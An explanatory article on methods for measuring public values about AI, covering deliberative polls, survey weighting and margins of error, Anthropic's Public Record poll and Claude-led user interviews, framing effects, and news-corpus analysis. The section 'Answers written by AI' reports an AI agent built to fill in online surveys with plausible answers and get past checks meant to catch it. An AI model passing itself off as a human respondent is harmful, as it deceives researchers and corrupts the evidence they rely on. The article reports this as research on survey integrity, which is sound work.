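# How to find out what the public wants from AI: news analysis, polls, citizens' assemblies and collective constitutions

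## What it means to measure the public's values

Companies that write rules for AI models and governments that write AI laws both say they want to follow the public's values, so they need to find out what those values are. They have four main methods: analysing large collections of news articles, polling, bringing ordinary citizens together to deliberate, and inviting the public to help write the rules that a model learns from. These methods sometimes give different results, and there is no independent record of the public's values to check them against.

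Someone drafting a chatbot's rules at an AI company might have to decide whether the chatbot may save a user's mention of an illness and bring it up a month later. A legislator drafting an AI bill faces nearly the same question when deciding whether a company must get consent before its product stores what people say about their health. Both want to do what the public wants, and both can probably find a poll that gives a percentage. Before relying on that percentage, they need to know what it measures.

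### Values, attitudes and preferences

A value is a general standard for judging what is good or right, such as the principle of privacy, that people should control who knows intimate things about them. An attitude is a leaning for or against something specific, such as unease about AI products that store personal conversations. A preference is a choice among specific options, such as wanting a chatbot to ask before it saves health details, rather than save them by default or never save them.

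A person's values may not predict her attitude to AI or what she wants from a chatbot. She may value privacy, feel relaxed about AI, and still want the chatbot to remember her diabetes so she doesn't have to explain it every time. If a poll records only that last wish, the drafter could easily conclude that she doesn't care about privacy.

Public values are a narrower class. The American public policy scholar Barry Bozeman defines them as the values that provide "normative consensus" about what rights and benefits citizens should have, what they owe to society, the state and one another, and what principles governments and policies should rest on. In other words, they are goals and entitlements that nearly everyone in a political community endorses, even when people disagree about how to reach them.

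Bozeman (2019), in *Public values*, surveyed more than 2,000 US citizens to see which values qualify as public values. According to Nelson (2026), in *What Do We Want From AI?*, an essay in the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*, over 90% backed free speech, religious freedom, physical liberty, equality between the sexes, equal civil rights, and safety from physical harm. Privacy, economic opportunity, access to health care, and protection for the interests of minorities each had more than 80% support.

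John P. Nelson, who has written a book with Bozeman, bases an argument about AI on these numbers. He says people's opinions of a new technology can change quickly as they learn about it, while the values behind those opinions change slowly. A poll that asks citizens to rate a particular AI policy therefore measures opinions that may still be changing. He would have pollsters ask about values as well, and he would put more money into deliberation, where people can work out how their values apply to the technology.

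This is plausible, though the essay offers no measurements of how fast either one changes. The steadiness also has a drawback, because people tend to agree more on broader questions, but their agreement is less help with specific decisions. Knowing that over 80% of Americans support privacy doesn't tell the drafter whether the chatbot may remember a diagnosis. When Bozeman gave respondents short stories in which they had to make a decision, their answers were inconsistent, despite the widespread agreement on the values in the abstract. The advocacy group PolicyLink similarly found in 2025 that Americans agreed on fairness as an ideal but split sharply over what it requires and how government should achieve it.

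### Raw and considered opinion

Answers also depend on how much people have thought before giving them. The political scientist James Fishkin designed the deliberative poll with this in mind. According to *Considered Opinions*, by Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, an ordinary poll shows what the public actually thinks, however little thought lies behind it. A deliberative poll aims to show what the public *would* think if it had more information and considered the matter more seriously.

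The first deliberative poll, on crime, took place in Manchester in April 1994. Interviewers questioned 869 people across Britain, and 301 of them then came for a weekend. They received balanced briefing papers, argued in small groups, questioned experts and politicians, and filled in the same policy questionnaire again. The first set of answers measures raw opinion, which is what people say without preparation, and the second measures considered opinion, which is what they say after receiving information and hearing other views.

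*What is Deliberative Polling®?*, from Fishkin's group at the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, attributes the gap to "rational ignorance" rather than blaming citizens. On this account, a single citizen has little reason to spend evenings studying an issue, so conventional polls mostly pick up impressions of headlines.

Raw opinion is as real as considered opinion. The legislator's voters will go to the polls with their raw opinions, and the considered opinion of a whole country is hypothetical, since only 301 people took part in the weekend. The Manchester event also didn't test Nelson's claim that values are stable. Luskin and colleagues asked about values only once, before the weekend, because they, like Nelson, expected them to change little.

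### Is there a public opinion to measure?

Some social scientists doubt that polls measure settled opinions. Philip Converse, an American political scientist, argued in 1964 that many people have no opinion on a policy until an interviewer asks for one. His evidence came from asking the same people the same questions at two-year intervals. The answers came close to what he called a "black-white" model, in which a small share of people answer the same way every time and a much larger share answer at random. He called answers given without a real opinion "non-attitudes".

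Poll results can look stable even when most of the answers are non-attitudes. Suppose 30 people in 100 hold a fixed view on a yes-or-no question and the other 70 answer as if flipping a coin. Asked again two years later, about 65 of the 100 will repeat their first answer, 30 because they mean it and 35 by chance. The overall percentage will barely change.

The main reply to Converse is that the problem lies in the questions. Answers to a single survey item contain random error because people misread it or hesitate between two options. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, averaged many items on the same broad issue so that these errors would cancel out. The resulting preferences were well structured and, with enough items, almost as stable as party loyalty. Even for single items, *Measurement error when surveying issue positions* attributes 76% of the variation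 in answers, on average, to real differences between people and 23% to random error.

But averaging also hides real wavering. Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing “What Goes with What”*, found a way to separate it from noise. Among Americans who answered four economic questions in both 1972 and 1976, going from one question to all four raised the average correlation between the two years from 0.43 to 0.61, much as the noise theory predicts. They then split people by whether they could say which presidential candidate stood further left on each issue. The correlation was 0.88 for those who got all four right but 0.36, even with averaging, for those who got none right. Across several such surveys, Freeder and colleagues conclude that only about 20% to 40% of US citizens hold stable views on many policy issues.

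So Converse was right about a large part of the public, at least on specific policies. That should worry anyone polling on AI rules. People who don't know where the parties stand on an issue tend to give different answers when asked again, and few voters could say which party favours consent rules for chatbot memory, if either has a position.

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu (1973), in *Public Opinion Does Not Exist*, attacked three assumptions behind every poll: that everyone can have an opinion, that all opinions carry equal weight, and that people agree on which questions are worth asking. He focused mostly on the third. In the files of French research institutes, he and his colleagues found fewer than 20 questions on education between 1960 and 1963, and more than 200 after the upheaval of May 1968. The institutes often asked whether politics belonged in secondary schools, but rarely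 whether to change the curriculum or teaching methods. He argued that the questions put to the public reflected the concerns of people in power, for whom education had become a problem.

The title overstates Bourdieu's position. He meant that public opinion does not exist in the form pollsters report, as a sum of separate answers that all count the same. He thought that organised groups pressing worked-out positions did exist, as did inclinations that people have not yet put into words.

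The best answer to Bourdieu draws on Verba (1996). *The Citizen as Respondent* points out that taking part in politics requires resources, which people hold unequally, so without polls officials get a biased picture of the public. A sample survey comes closest to correcting this, because researchers seek people out and taking part requires almost nothing of them. This is a good reply about who gets heard, but it doesn't address Bourdieu's point about the questions, which matters more when the company that makes the chatbot also writes the questionnaire.

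### Four methods, and the document they feed

News-corpus analysis uses software to sort a large collection of articles and measure how often different concerns or values appear. It is inexpensive and can cover years of past articles, but it captures what journalists and the people they quote say. Bourdieu suggested a similar method, a content analysis of the press that would map the positions available to people.

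Pollsters ask a sample of the population fixed questions and report the share who gave each answer. Opinion polls cover many people quickly and record raw opinion.

Mini-publics are groups of citizens chosen by lot to deliberate on an issue, usually with a balance of age, sex, region and education. Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls are both mini-publics. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) proposes a global assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments, on how fast the most advanced AI should develop.

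In the newest method, members of the public propose or vote on principles for a model, and a developer trains the model on those with broad support, as Anthropic did in one experiment. The public's answers go almost directly into a product.

Such an exercise informs a value specification, a written statement of how an AI model should behave that its developer uses to train or judge it. OpenAI's Model Spec is one example, and a constitution, a set of principles in plain language, is another. One common way of training on a constitution has two stages. In the first, the model answers a prompt, criticises its answer using a principle and rewrites it, and the developer then trains the model on the rewritten answers. In the second, the model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle, and those choices supply the reward for further training. A sentence about privacy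 takes effect through thousands of small comparisons like these, and where it is vague, its effect depends on how the model interprets it.

### Where error gets in

Five steps lie between what a citizen thinks and a rule in a specification or a statute. Error can enter at each.

1. **Who is heard.** Polls contain too many people who follow politics and do volunteer work, according to Pew Research Center's *What 2020’s Election Poll Errors Tell Us*, and probably too few who distrust institutions. The party mix seems to matter less than one might fear. When Pew reweighted its surveys to turn Joe Biden's actual 4.4-point lead into a 12-point one, answers to 48 issue questions moved by less than one point on average. Missing the distrustful could do more damage on AI, where trust in companies and experts is part of the subject.

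2. **What they are asked.** *LKValues* (2026), a project to align language models with Sri Lankan values, found in pilot work that many respondents rated "political freedom" as not very important when a question named it. They endorsed the idea more strongly when a question described a situation involving it.

3. **How answers are read.** Someone, or some software, has to turn free text into categories or scores. A company's letter that mentions privacy six times may show deep concern, or a careful lawyer.

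4. **How they are combined.** Bourdieu gives the example of a poll with 20% in favour, 50% against and 30% who don't reply. Drop the silent 30% and the result becomes 29% to 71%. Neither version is false, but the second one hides that almost a third of the sample took no side.

5. **How the result is turned into rules.** Support for privacy could become "never store health details", "ask first" or "let users delete what they like". The public may have endorsed the value without ever seeing these options, in which case the drafter has made the choice.

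### Checking a method without a right answer

Psychologists met this difficulty long before anyone polled on AI. They wanted to measure things like anxiety, which no one can observe directly, and they needed a way to tell whether a test captured them. Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures what it is said to measure. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, argued that researchers must investigate construct validity whenever no outside standard is fully adequate.

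Some polls can be checked against an outside standard, as when an election forecast is compared with the vote count. On factual topics such as employment and vaccination, Pew Research Center found that national polls come within a few percentage points, on average, of large federal surveys with high response rates. Opinions have no such benchmark, and Pew acknowledges that "we don't know for sure how accurate issue polling is." Values are harder still to check, because even a complete census would record only what people say when asked.

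That leaves indirect evidence, which can be strong. Cronbach and Meehl use the thermometer as their example. People first judged heat by touch, a poor standard. Mercury thermometers roughly agreed with touch, gave different observers the same reading, and made other regularities clearer. Eventually they replaced touch, the standard they were first checked against. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), which compares the answers of AI models with those of human survey respondents, also treats validity as an argument built from several kinds of evidence. For public values, there are three main kinds.

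The first is agreement between methods. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (Batzdorfer and Santagiustina, 2026) studied 348 respondents to the European Commission's consultation on AI regulation who had both filled in a survey and submitted free text. In each of five rounds, a language model scored every text from 0 to 5 for concern about safety, concern about rights and the importance of explainability. The rounds agreed almost perfectly, with coefficients above 0.99, but the scores correlated only weakly with the same respondents' survey answers, with correlations from 0.03 to 0.18.

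So the software was very consistent, but it measured something other than the survey answers. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina think it measured how respondents present themselves in public. Business associations expressed more concern in their texts than in the survey, while for public authorities the gap was smaller or reversed. But a low correlation alone can't show which measure is wrong, or whether the concept should be split in two. High agreement can mislead too, because two polls that miss the same people will share the same error.

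Stability over time is the second kind of evidence. If support for privacy fell from 80% to 50% in six months with no major event in between, either the question was poor or it did not measure a value. A steady total can hide individuals changing their answers, as the coin-flippers showed, so researchers need to question the same people again. For policy preferences, change may be a good sign, since a deliberative weekend that never changed anyone's answers would be hard to justify.

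The last is sensitivity to wording. Two fair phrasings of one question should produce about the same result, but in the Sri Lankan pilot they did not. *LKValues* attributes this to respondents not knowing a term rather than rejecting the value, which may well be right. But the situation described in the question may instead have drawn on sympathies that had little to do with political freedom. Deciding between these explanations would take more questions, some that explain the term and others that change the situation.

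## How polls and large interview studies measure views on AI

In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, published the first results of a poll series called the Anthropic Public Record. The polling firm YouGov had surveyed 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025. Job loss was the most common fear, with 64% of Americans worried about it. That figure depends on whom YouGov surveyed, how much weight each person's answers got, what the questions were, and which answers counted as "worried". Anthropic (2026) disclosed enough of these choices for a reader to trace how the panel's answers produced the published figure.

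### Who answers, and how much each answer counts

YouGov drew its respondents from its online panel, a pool of people who have signed up to take surveys. It aimed for about 1,000 people in most states and about 500 in a few small ones. In each state, it set quotas (target numbers of respondents) by age, gender, education, and race or ethnicity. Quotas stop a sample from filling up with whoever answers fastest, but they can't add people who aren't on the panel. In Alaska, YouGov aimed for about 1,000 respondents and got 232.

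Large samples in every state make it possible to compare states such as Iowa, where 71% worry about job loss, and Mississippi, where 57% do. Without weighting, they would also skew the national results toward small states. About one American in nine lives in California, so a proportional sample would have had nearly 5,800 Californians, but no state in the poll had more than 1,902 respondents. Weighting corrects this by counting each Californian's answers about three times and each Wyoming resident's as only a fraction of one person's. The weights also bring age, gender, education, and race or ethnicity into line with census figures.

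Weighting makes a poll's results less precise. Suppose half of a population has a degree, but a poll of 100 people reaches 80 graduates and 20 non-graduates. Each graduate then gets a weight of 0.625 and each non-graduate a weight of 2.5, so the 20 non-graduates account for half of the weighted result. Statisticians express the loss of precision as an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted people who would give the same precision. They calculate it by squaring the sum of the weights and dividing by the sum of the squared weights. Here that is 10,000 divided by 156.25, or 64 people.

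Weights also correct only for characteristics the pollster has measured. The 20 non-graduates who joined a survey panel have to represent all those who would never join one, and who may feel differently about technology. The Public Record covers people who use the internet, but its weights match the whole population aged 16 and over, so its respondents also represent Americans who are offline. This matters in a poll about AI because people without internet access can hardly use a chatbot.

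### What the margin of error covers

For a simple random sample, the margin of error at the usual 95% confidence level is:

margin of error = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

Here p is the share of people who gave a particular answer and n is the number of people in the sample. If pollsters drew many such samples, about 19 in 20 results would fall within the margin of the true figure. The margin is widest when p is 50%, so pollsters usually quote it for that case.

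For 51,993 people, the formula gives a margin of error of 0.43 percentage points, but Anthropic reports 0.6. The margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so a margin of 0.6 implies an effective sample of about half the people who took part ((0.43 / 0.6)² ≈ 0.51). Most of this reduction probably comes from the state samples.

A smaller poll shows the same effect. Researchers questioned 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 for the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They published a design effect of 1.68, the factor by which weighting and sample design inflate the variance. The sample therefore provides about as much information as 790 people chosen at random, and the margin of error is about 3.5 points. Annenberg used a probability-based panel, meaning that the organisers pick people at random and invite them to join, so the formula suits it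 better than it suits a panel of volunteers. Volunteers are not drawn at random, so their margin depends on the assumption that, after weighting, people on the panel think like people off it.

The margin of error also excludes errors that arise after sampling. Fox News warns readers of its AI poll that "question wording and order can influence results" in addition to sampling error. None of these errors shrinks as the sample grows. If panel members worry about AI 3 points more than the public does, a survey of 52,000 of them will overstate the public's worry by about 3 points, despite its small margin of error.

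The national figures in the Public Record are probably not much more accurate than those of a good poll of 2,000 people. Its large sample is mainly useful for studying small groups. About 6% of Americans used AI every day both at work and at home in late 2025. The Public Record includes 2,717 of them, while a poll of 1,000 people would include about 60.

### How answers become a headline

Anthropic asked respondents to flag which of 20 possible harms from AI concerned them personally and to rate their worry on a five-point scale. It counted anyone who chose "somewhat worried", the second-lowest point, or higher as worried.

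The 64% therefore includes both a translator who expects to lose her work next year and a retiree who feels a little uneasy when he reads about layoffs. Moving the cut-off could change the headline figure a lot. In an invented example where the 64% is split evenly across the four boxes, with 16% in each, counting only the top two would give 32%.

The same data would support a calmer headline, because even with this broad definition of worry, most respondents were not worried about 17 of the 20 harms.

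For hopes, respondents had to pick their top three from a list of 17, and 48% picked curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's. The three-pick limit meant the average hope couldn't get more than about 18%, while every harm could in principle have reached 100%. The 64% and 48% figures therefore can't establish that fear of job loss is more common than hope for cures, and Anthropic warns that the two sets of numbers aren't comparable.

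Worrying about something is also different from expecting it. In a May 2026 poll by CBS News (2026), 65% of adults thought AI would reduce the number of jobs in the US. This is close to Anthropic's figure, but the retiree may expect job losses without worrying about them, and the translator may worry about a loss she thinks is unlikely.

### Regulation, liability and trust

In the Public Record, 71% of Americans want the government to play a part in developing and regulating AI, including 79% of Democrats, 69% of independents and 68% of Republicans. As Anthropic describes it, the item combines developing AI with regulating it, so someone who wants the government to fund AI research and someone who wants it to license chatbots could both agree.

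Other pollsters have asked more directly, and the result holds up well:

- In YouGov's *Industry Regulation* (2026), a March poll that covered 45 industries, 59% wanted AI "much more" regulated and another 20% "somewhat more". That makes 79%, against 55% for tobacco and 56% for oil and gas, so people weren't simply asking for more regulation of everything.
- At the Annenberg Public Policy Center, researchers found that 65% thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI.
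- Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts support for more regulation at 66% in October, with 12% wanting less.

Polls with differently worded questions and different panels all found clear majorities, which makes the result believable. But those majorities agree only on a general direction, and a legislator writing a bill needs more detail. When Anthropic asked about eight specific areas, majorities favored more than a minimal government role only in privacy (56%) and child safety (52%).

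Researchers can take a bundled question apart with a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of a proposal at once to see which ones affect support. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents compare pairs of regulatory proposals that differ in purpose (safety or innovation), author (government or technology firms) and level (national or international). This design can separate support for regulation from support for whoever would write it.

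Anthropic asked respondents what would best ensure that AI develops in humanity's interest, and they could choose three answers. The most common choice was holding AI companies legally liable for harm (47%). Fewer chose putting safety ahead of growth (44%), independent watchdogs with real power (29%) or slowing development for safety (27%).

Respondents had to choose their top three remedies, so the last figure measures how many prioritize slowing down, and people who left it out may still support it strongly. In October 2026, Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported an AP-NORC poll in which 64% said that AI was developing "too fast", a view that someone can hold while putting three other remedies first.

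Only 15% of respondents trust AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution on Anthropic's list. By comparison, 20% trust the federal government and 43% trust independent experts. In August 2026, 46% of Americans expressed confidence in AI itself to act in the public interest, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, but this is not evidence that they trust AI companies' decisions.

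### Changing the alternatives

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (June 2026) reported a poll that asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. Sixty-six percent chose mandatory safety standards over a ban on more powerful AI systems, which 21% preferred. When the choice was between a temporary ban and no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation.

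The figures of 21% and 63% support for a ban both measure support relative to something else. The AI Policy Institute calls the ban temporary only in the second case, so the comparison doesn't isolate a single change. Still, a gap of 42 points is hard to attribute to that word alone. Campaigners on either side could quote the figure they prefer, and a reader who never saw the alternative wouldn't know they had done so.

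What people read just before a question can also change their answers. In a preregistered experiment with 2,142 Americans, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta described AI's environmental effects as either positive or negative (*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, 2025). The positive message made people more optimistic about those effects, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for AI-based technology. The experiment tested framing rather than question wording, but pollsters often put a sentence of background before a question, and that sentence could have the same effect.

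Poll answers may also depend on what people take "AI" to mean. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) suggests that people who object to decisions by AI may be picturing a far more autonomous machine than the statistical software that organisations widely use. It recommends that researchers vary the definition they give and see whether the answers change. This simple test would be worth running before anyone bases a rule on the finding that the public opposes AI decisions.

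### Polls that include arguments

CSAIP, a US group that develops economic policies for AI, worked with the polling firm Blue Rose Research to test 79 economic policies on 56,000 Americans, from wage insurance to a national wealth fund. Respondents read a very short argument for a policy and another against it, then said whether they supported or opposed it, with no "undecided" option.

CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) reports net support, which is the share in favour minus the share against. After the arguments, 61 of the 79 policies had more supporters than opponents, and the top dozen had net support of at least 40 points, a split of 70 to 30 or better. Job retraining and compensation for workers who lose out to automation did well.

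Including the arguments is better than asking the question alone, because it shows whether people still support a policy after hearing a first objection. But it gives them far less to consider than a deliberative poll, where participants spend a weekend in briefings and discussion. And because there was no "undecided" option, the 70–30 split includes people who made up an answer on the spot, as many do when asked about unfamiliar policies.

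Survey results also depend heavily on who writes the opposing arguments, since weak ones would inflate support for every policy. Experts from each side of the debate reviewed the briefings for the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a 2025 survey of 1,202 adults, and checked that the arguments were the strongest available. This safeguard matters most when a survey's sponsor wants a particular answer.

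CSAIP included a useful control, a set of ordinary economic policies that don't mention AI. Majorities supported 31 of the 48 policies that mention AI and, by subtraction, apparently 30 of the 31 that don't. If so, the survey is weaker evidence that Americans want a response *to AI* than its summary suggests, because they may mostly like redistribution and job training regardless of AI.

A majority for or against a policy also doesn't show how much people care about it. In Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), AI ranked 30th of 40 issues in importance in March, although it was rising faster than any other. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026), published by Semafor, reports a September poll of 1,502 registered voters that ranked AI last of 13 issues. A legislator might conclude that most voters agree with her about AI but that few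 will base their vote on it.

### Interviews with 80,508 Claude users

All these polls give people a set of answers to choose from, but Anthropic has also let people answer in their own words. For one week in December 2025, it invited Claude users to an interview, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026) describes how the interviews worked.

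A version of Claude conducted the interviews, asking everyone the same set of questions and adding follow-ups based on their answers. To learn about people's hopes, it asked, "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" Later it asked whether AI could develop in ways "contrary to your vision or what you value". Separate Claude-based classifiers then sorted each interview into categories. They assigned each person one main hope but could assign several concerns, with an average of 2.3 concerns per person.

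Follow-up questions can reveal things that a tick-box would miss. Many people first talked about productivity but, when the interviewer asked what that would make possible, said they wanted more time with their families. A poll would probably have counted their answers as "productivity".

The study's weak point is its sample, which consisted entirely of customers who had found Claude useful enough to keep using it and were willing to spend time talking about it. Sentiment was positive in 67% of interviews, but that is very weak evidence of how the world's population views AI.

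The Public Record includes people who don't use AI, so it gives an idea of how much leaving them out would change a poll's results. Among Americans, 54% of those who use AI at work every day worry about job loss, compared with 70% of those who never use it. For worry about becoming mentally dependent on AI, the figures are 46% and 62%. A poll of only daily work users would have put fear of job loss 10 points too low.

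On other questions, surveying only users would change the results little. Among the heaviest users, who use AI daily both at work and at home, 74% want government involvement, compared with 71% overall. Rutgers found that 48% of daily users were worried about AI in general, compared with half of all Americans. Because the gap between users and the public varies by question, no fixed correction would turn a survey of users into a survey of the public.

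In the interviews, only 22% raised jobs and the economy as a concern, far below even the 54%. The share among North American interviewees was about 25%, so geography doesn't explain the gap. It is probably due mainly to the format. In the Public Record, people rated "job loss" from a list, while interviewees had to think of it themselves, after several minutes of describing what they hoped AI would do for them.

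The gap is even wider for existential risk. About 7% of interviewees brought up dangers such as uncontrollable AI or human extinction, while Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans in September 2026 were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. The two groups of people differ, but a good part of the gap must come from asking directly. People answering an open question mention what is already on their minds, whereas people answering a closed one only have to agree that something the pollster mentions is worrying, so neither figure is a reliable count of those who fear extinction.

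The results also depend on how the classifiers are set up. In the same set of interviews, the classifiers counted 27% of people as worried about unreliable AI when they sorted answers to the question about concerns, but found the theme for 37% when they looked for it anywhere in the interview as a harm to decision-making.

An earlier test of the interviewer on 1,250 professionals gives another reason for caution. Anthropic (2025) compared what they said about their work with logs of how people use Claude. In the interviews, 65% described AI's main role as working with them on a task rather than doing it for them, but only 47% of tasks in the logs fit that description. The samples differed, so this doesn't prove that anyone misremembered. Anthropic also notes that people knew an AI was interviewing them about AI, which may have changed what they said.

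### One question in 24 countries

The World Values Survey, a long-running international study, asks whether AI is good or bad for humanity. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) analysed provisional answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries, collected from 2024 onwards.

Of the people who picked "good" or "bad", 57% picked "good". But about 7,000 people picked neither, including 4,730 who had never heard of AI and 1,963 who didn't know. When they are included, the share who picked "good" falls to 47%. A headline writer could truthfully report either that most people with a view think AI is good for humanity or that fewer than half of respondents do.

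How a poll treats "don't know" answers matters more in some countries than in others. Flanders and Nungsari found that it could change the estimated share of people able to judge AI by as much as 32.4 percentage points. The data for Morocco and Singapore include nobody who hadn't heard of AI, which may reflect the questionnaire or its translation rather than universal awareness. This makes rankings of countries by enthusiasm for AI suspect. The group with the highest approval (Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco) also had the smallest share of people who gave a view.

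A general belief that science and technology make the world better was the strongest predictor of a favourable answer, and it was among the leading predictors in all 24 countries. Broader values predicted much less. Flanders and Nungsari sorted respondents into 11 groups by their values and social position, without using their views on AI. Approval ranged from 49% in the least favourable group to 62% in the most favourable, and differences between the groups accounted for 0.7% of the variation between individuals. Knowing that someone is religious, or secular and liberal, therefore barely helps predict whether they think AI is good for humanity.

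A single poll question about whether AI is good or bad can't show what people had in mind when they answered. For example, a farmer may have been thinking of crop forecasts, and a clerk of being replaced by AI.

### Answers written by AI

Chatbots may now be writing some of the answers to online polls. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent that Westwood built to fill in surveys. The agent gave coherent, plausible answers and got past checks meant to catch it. Westwood concluded that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer comes from a person.

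In their *Reply to Westwood* (2026), Rothschild, Barari and colleagues object that Westwood conflated several problems. A person may ask a chatbot for help with a question or hand a whole survey to an AI agent. An agent might also run its own panel account, with a believable history, and take survey after survey. Rothschild and colleagues argue that Westwood showed an agent can complete a survey, but not that it can remain on a well-run panel. The distinction is a good one, although one of them works for the survey platform Prolific and another used to advise it, so they have an interest in the answer.

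The best evidence on how often people use chatbots to complete online surveys and tasks comes from their chat histories. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with 712,930 surveys and tasks those workers had submitted. The workers had used ChatGPT for 1% of them. Five percent of the workers accounted for 64% of the cases, and the rate did not detectably rise over more than three years.

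At that level, the damage to a poll is small, since 1% of answers can't move any percentage by more than one point. But more than half of the affected submissions had AI help with a subjective answer, such as an attitude or preference, which is what a poll about AI collects. About half involved ratings, choices or other short answers, which Prolific's detector for AI-written text doesn't screen. Workers were paid for 99.6% of their AI-assisted submissions, so they had little reason to stop. Sehgal and colleagues could see only ChatGPT use, although most of the workers also used other AI services.

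Prolific is one of the better platforms, and AI-assisted answers can be far more common elsewhere. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) found them in under 10% of responses on Prolific and over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Its surveys had only 250 respondents in total, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference is large enough to take seriously. Asking people not to use AI and blocking copy-and-paste reduced AI use but did not necessarily improve the data.

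Human fraud may be a bigger problem than bots. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, a researcher describes inviting suspicious respondents to video interviews and finding real people, part of a global industry that fills in surveys for money. They answered yes more often than no, perhaps to qualify for more surveys. If 60% of genuine respondents to a poll support an AI rule, and one respondent in ten is a fraud who always says yes, the poll will show 64% support.

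### Sponsors, and what polls do best

Nearly everyone who pays for an AI poll has an interest in the results. Anthropic sells AI, and it followed the Public Record's results with a reminder of its own policy proposals. It also told people in the December interviews that it would use their answers to "improve our models and services", according to its privacy pages. CSAIP promotes economic policies of the kind it tests. The September poll in which AI came last of 13 issues was from a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a politician the AI industry had campaigned against.

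A poll can be accurate even if its sponsor has a stake in the result. Anthropic published a 15% trust rating for AI companies, and the Bores poll included a ranking that does little to help a campaign about AI. A sponsor is more likely to influence which questions the pollster asks and which result goes in the title. Comparing polls from sponsors with different interests helps reveal this influence, and on regulation their results largely agree.

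Despite these faults, a poll is the only method here that can estimate how many people in a whole country hold a view, including those who have never used AI and would never volunteer to discuss it. Repeated polls can also show how views change. Navigator Research found that support for more regulation had risen six points since December 2025. In late 2024, Rutgers found that 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans did, although overall confidence had barely changed.

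Trends like these depend less on the choices behind a headline, as long as the pollster makes the same choices each time. Anthropic plans to repeat the Public Record regularly. If it keeps the same scale and the same definition of "worried", a rise from 64% to 74% would be good evidence that more people had started to worry, though neither number measures how worried they are.

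## How news text is turned into a measure of public concern

Poll results depend on how pollsters word their questions and on who agrees to answer. Researchers who analyse news don't have to question anyone, because they use articles that journalists have already written. These articles are cheap to collect and appear daily in almost every country. Anyone can also search old articles, for example to see what newspapers printed about facial recognition in 2015, even if nobody polled the public about it at the time.

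Journalists also report harms that companies have little reason to publicise. Journalists helped expose the Dutch child benefits scandal, in which tax officials relying partly on an algorithm wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. They also investigated COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) cites both cases in arguing that people who assess AI risks should draw on the news as well as on experts. It claims only that the news gives a "partial, yet broad, view of public concerns".

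### From 921,057 links to 12,385 articles

Allaham and colleagues wanted to know which AI risks get the most coverage. They searched GDELT, a database that tracks online news around the world, for 40 terms such as "ChatGPT" and "facial recognition". GDELT supplied web addresses rather than full articles, so they had to download the text. The search covered articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 by outlets in the US, the UK, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa.

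| Step | What remained | What dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Search GDELT for 40 terms | 921,057 links | Articles in other languages, or with none of the terms |
| Keep only outlets on a list of national news sites | 178,172 links | Aggregators, press releases and every unlisted outlet |
| Download the text | 31,252 articles | Deleted pages and articles behind paywalls or sign-up walls |
| Ask GPT-4o which articles describe an effect of AI | 20,935 articles | Articles in which GPT-4o found no effect |
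| Ask GPT-4o to list the negative effects | 36,793 harms from 12,385 articles | Articles with only positive effects |

About 1.3% of the links contributed to the results. Each step removed particular kinds of article, so the 12,385 that remained were not a random selection. If they were, the low percentage would hardly matter, since that many articles is plenty.

The 40 search terms came from phrases common in *New York Times* articles on AI and in news reports of AI failures. They include "virtual reality" and "weapons system", so the search probably returned some stories that have little to do with AI. It would also have missed a story about a "computer program" that cuts people's benefits if the reporter used none of the terms.

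Restricting the search to English had a larger effect, especially outside the US and the UK. It excluded articles in Hindi, Hebrew and Zulu. Two outlets, the *Times of India* and NDTV, supplied 76% of the Indian articles. The *Daily Maverick* supplied 148 of the 206 South African articles, so the figures for South Africa mostly reflect one English-language news site.

Allaham and colleagues kept only links to the 1,064 outlets on a list of national news sites from the research project Media Cloud, which removed four-fifths of the links. They did this to get rid of press releases and sites that republish other people's news, but it also removed any genuine newsroom missing from the list. The published counts don't show how many of the removed links came from genuine newsrooms.

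The researchers could download an article from only 17.5% of the remaining links. Some pages no longer existed, and others were behind a paywall or a sign-up form. The sample includes some articles from newspapers that charge readers, such as the *New York Times* and *The Times* of London, but *Forbes* contributed more articles than any other outlet. Six business outlets (*Forbes*, *Fortune*, *Business Insider*, CNBC, Benzinga and Fox Business) together account for more than a third of the US articles. The sample may well contain more about jobs and markets than the news that most Americans see.

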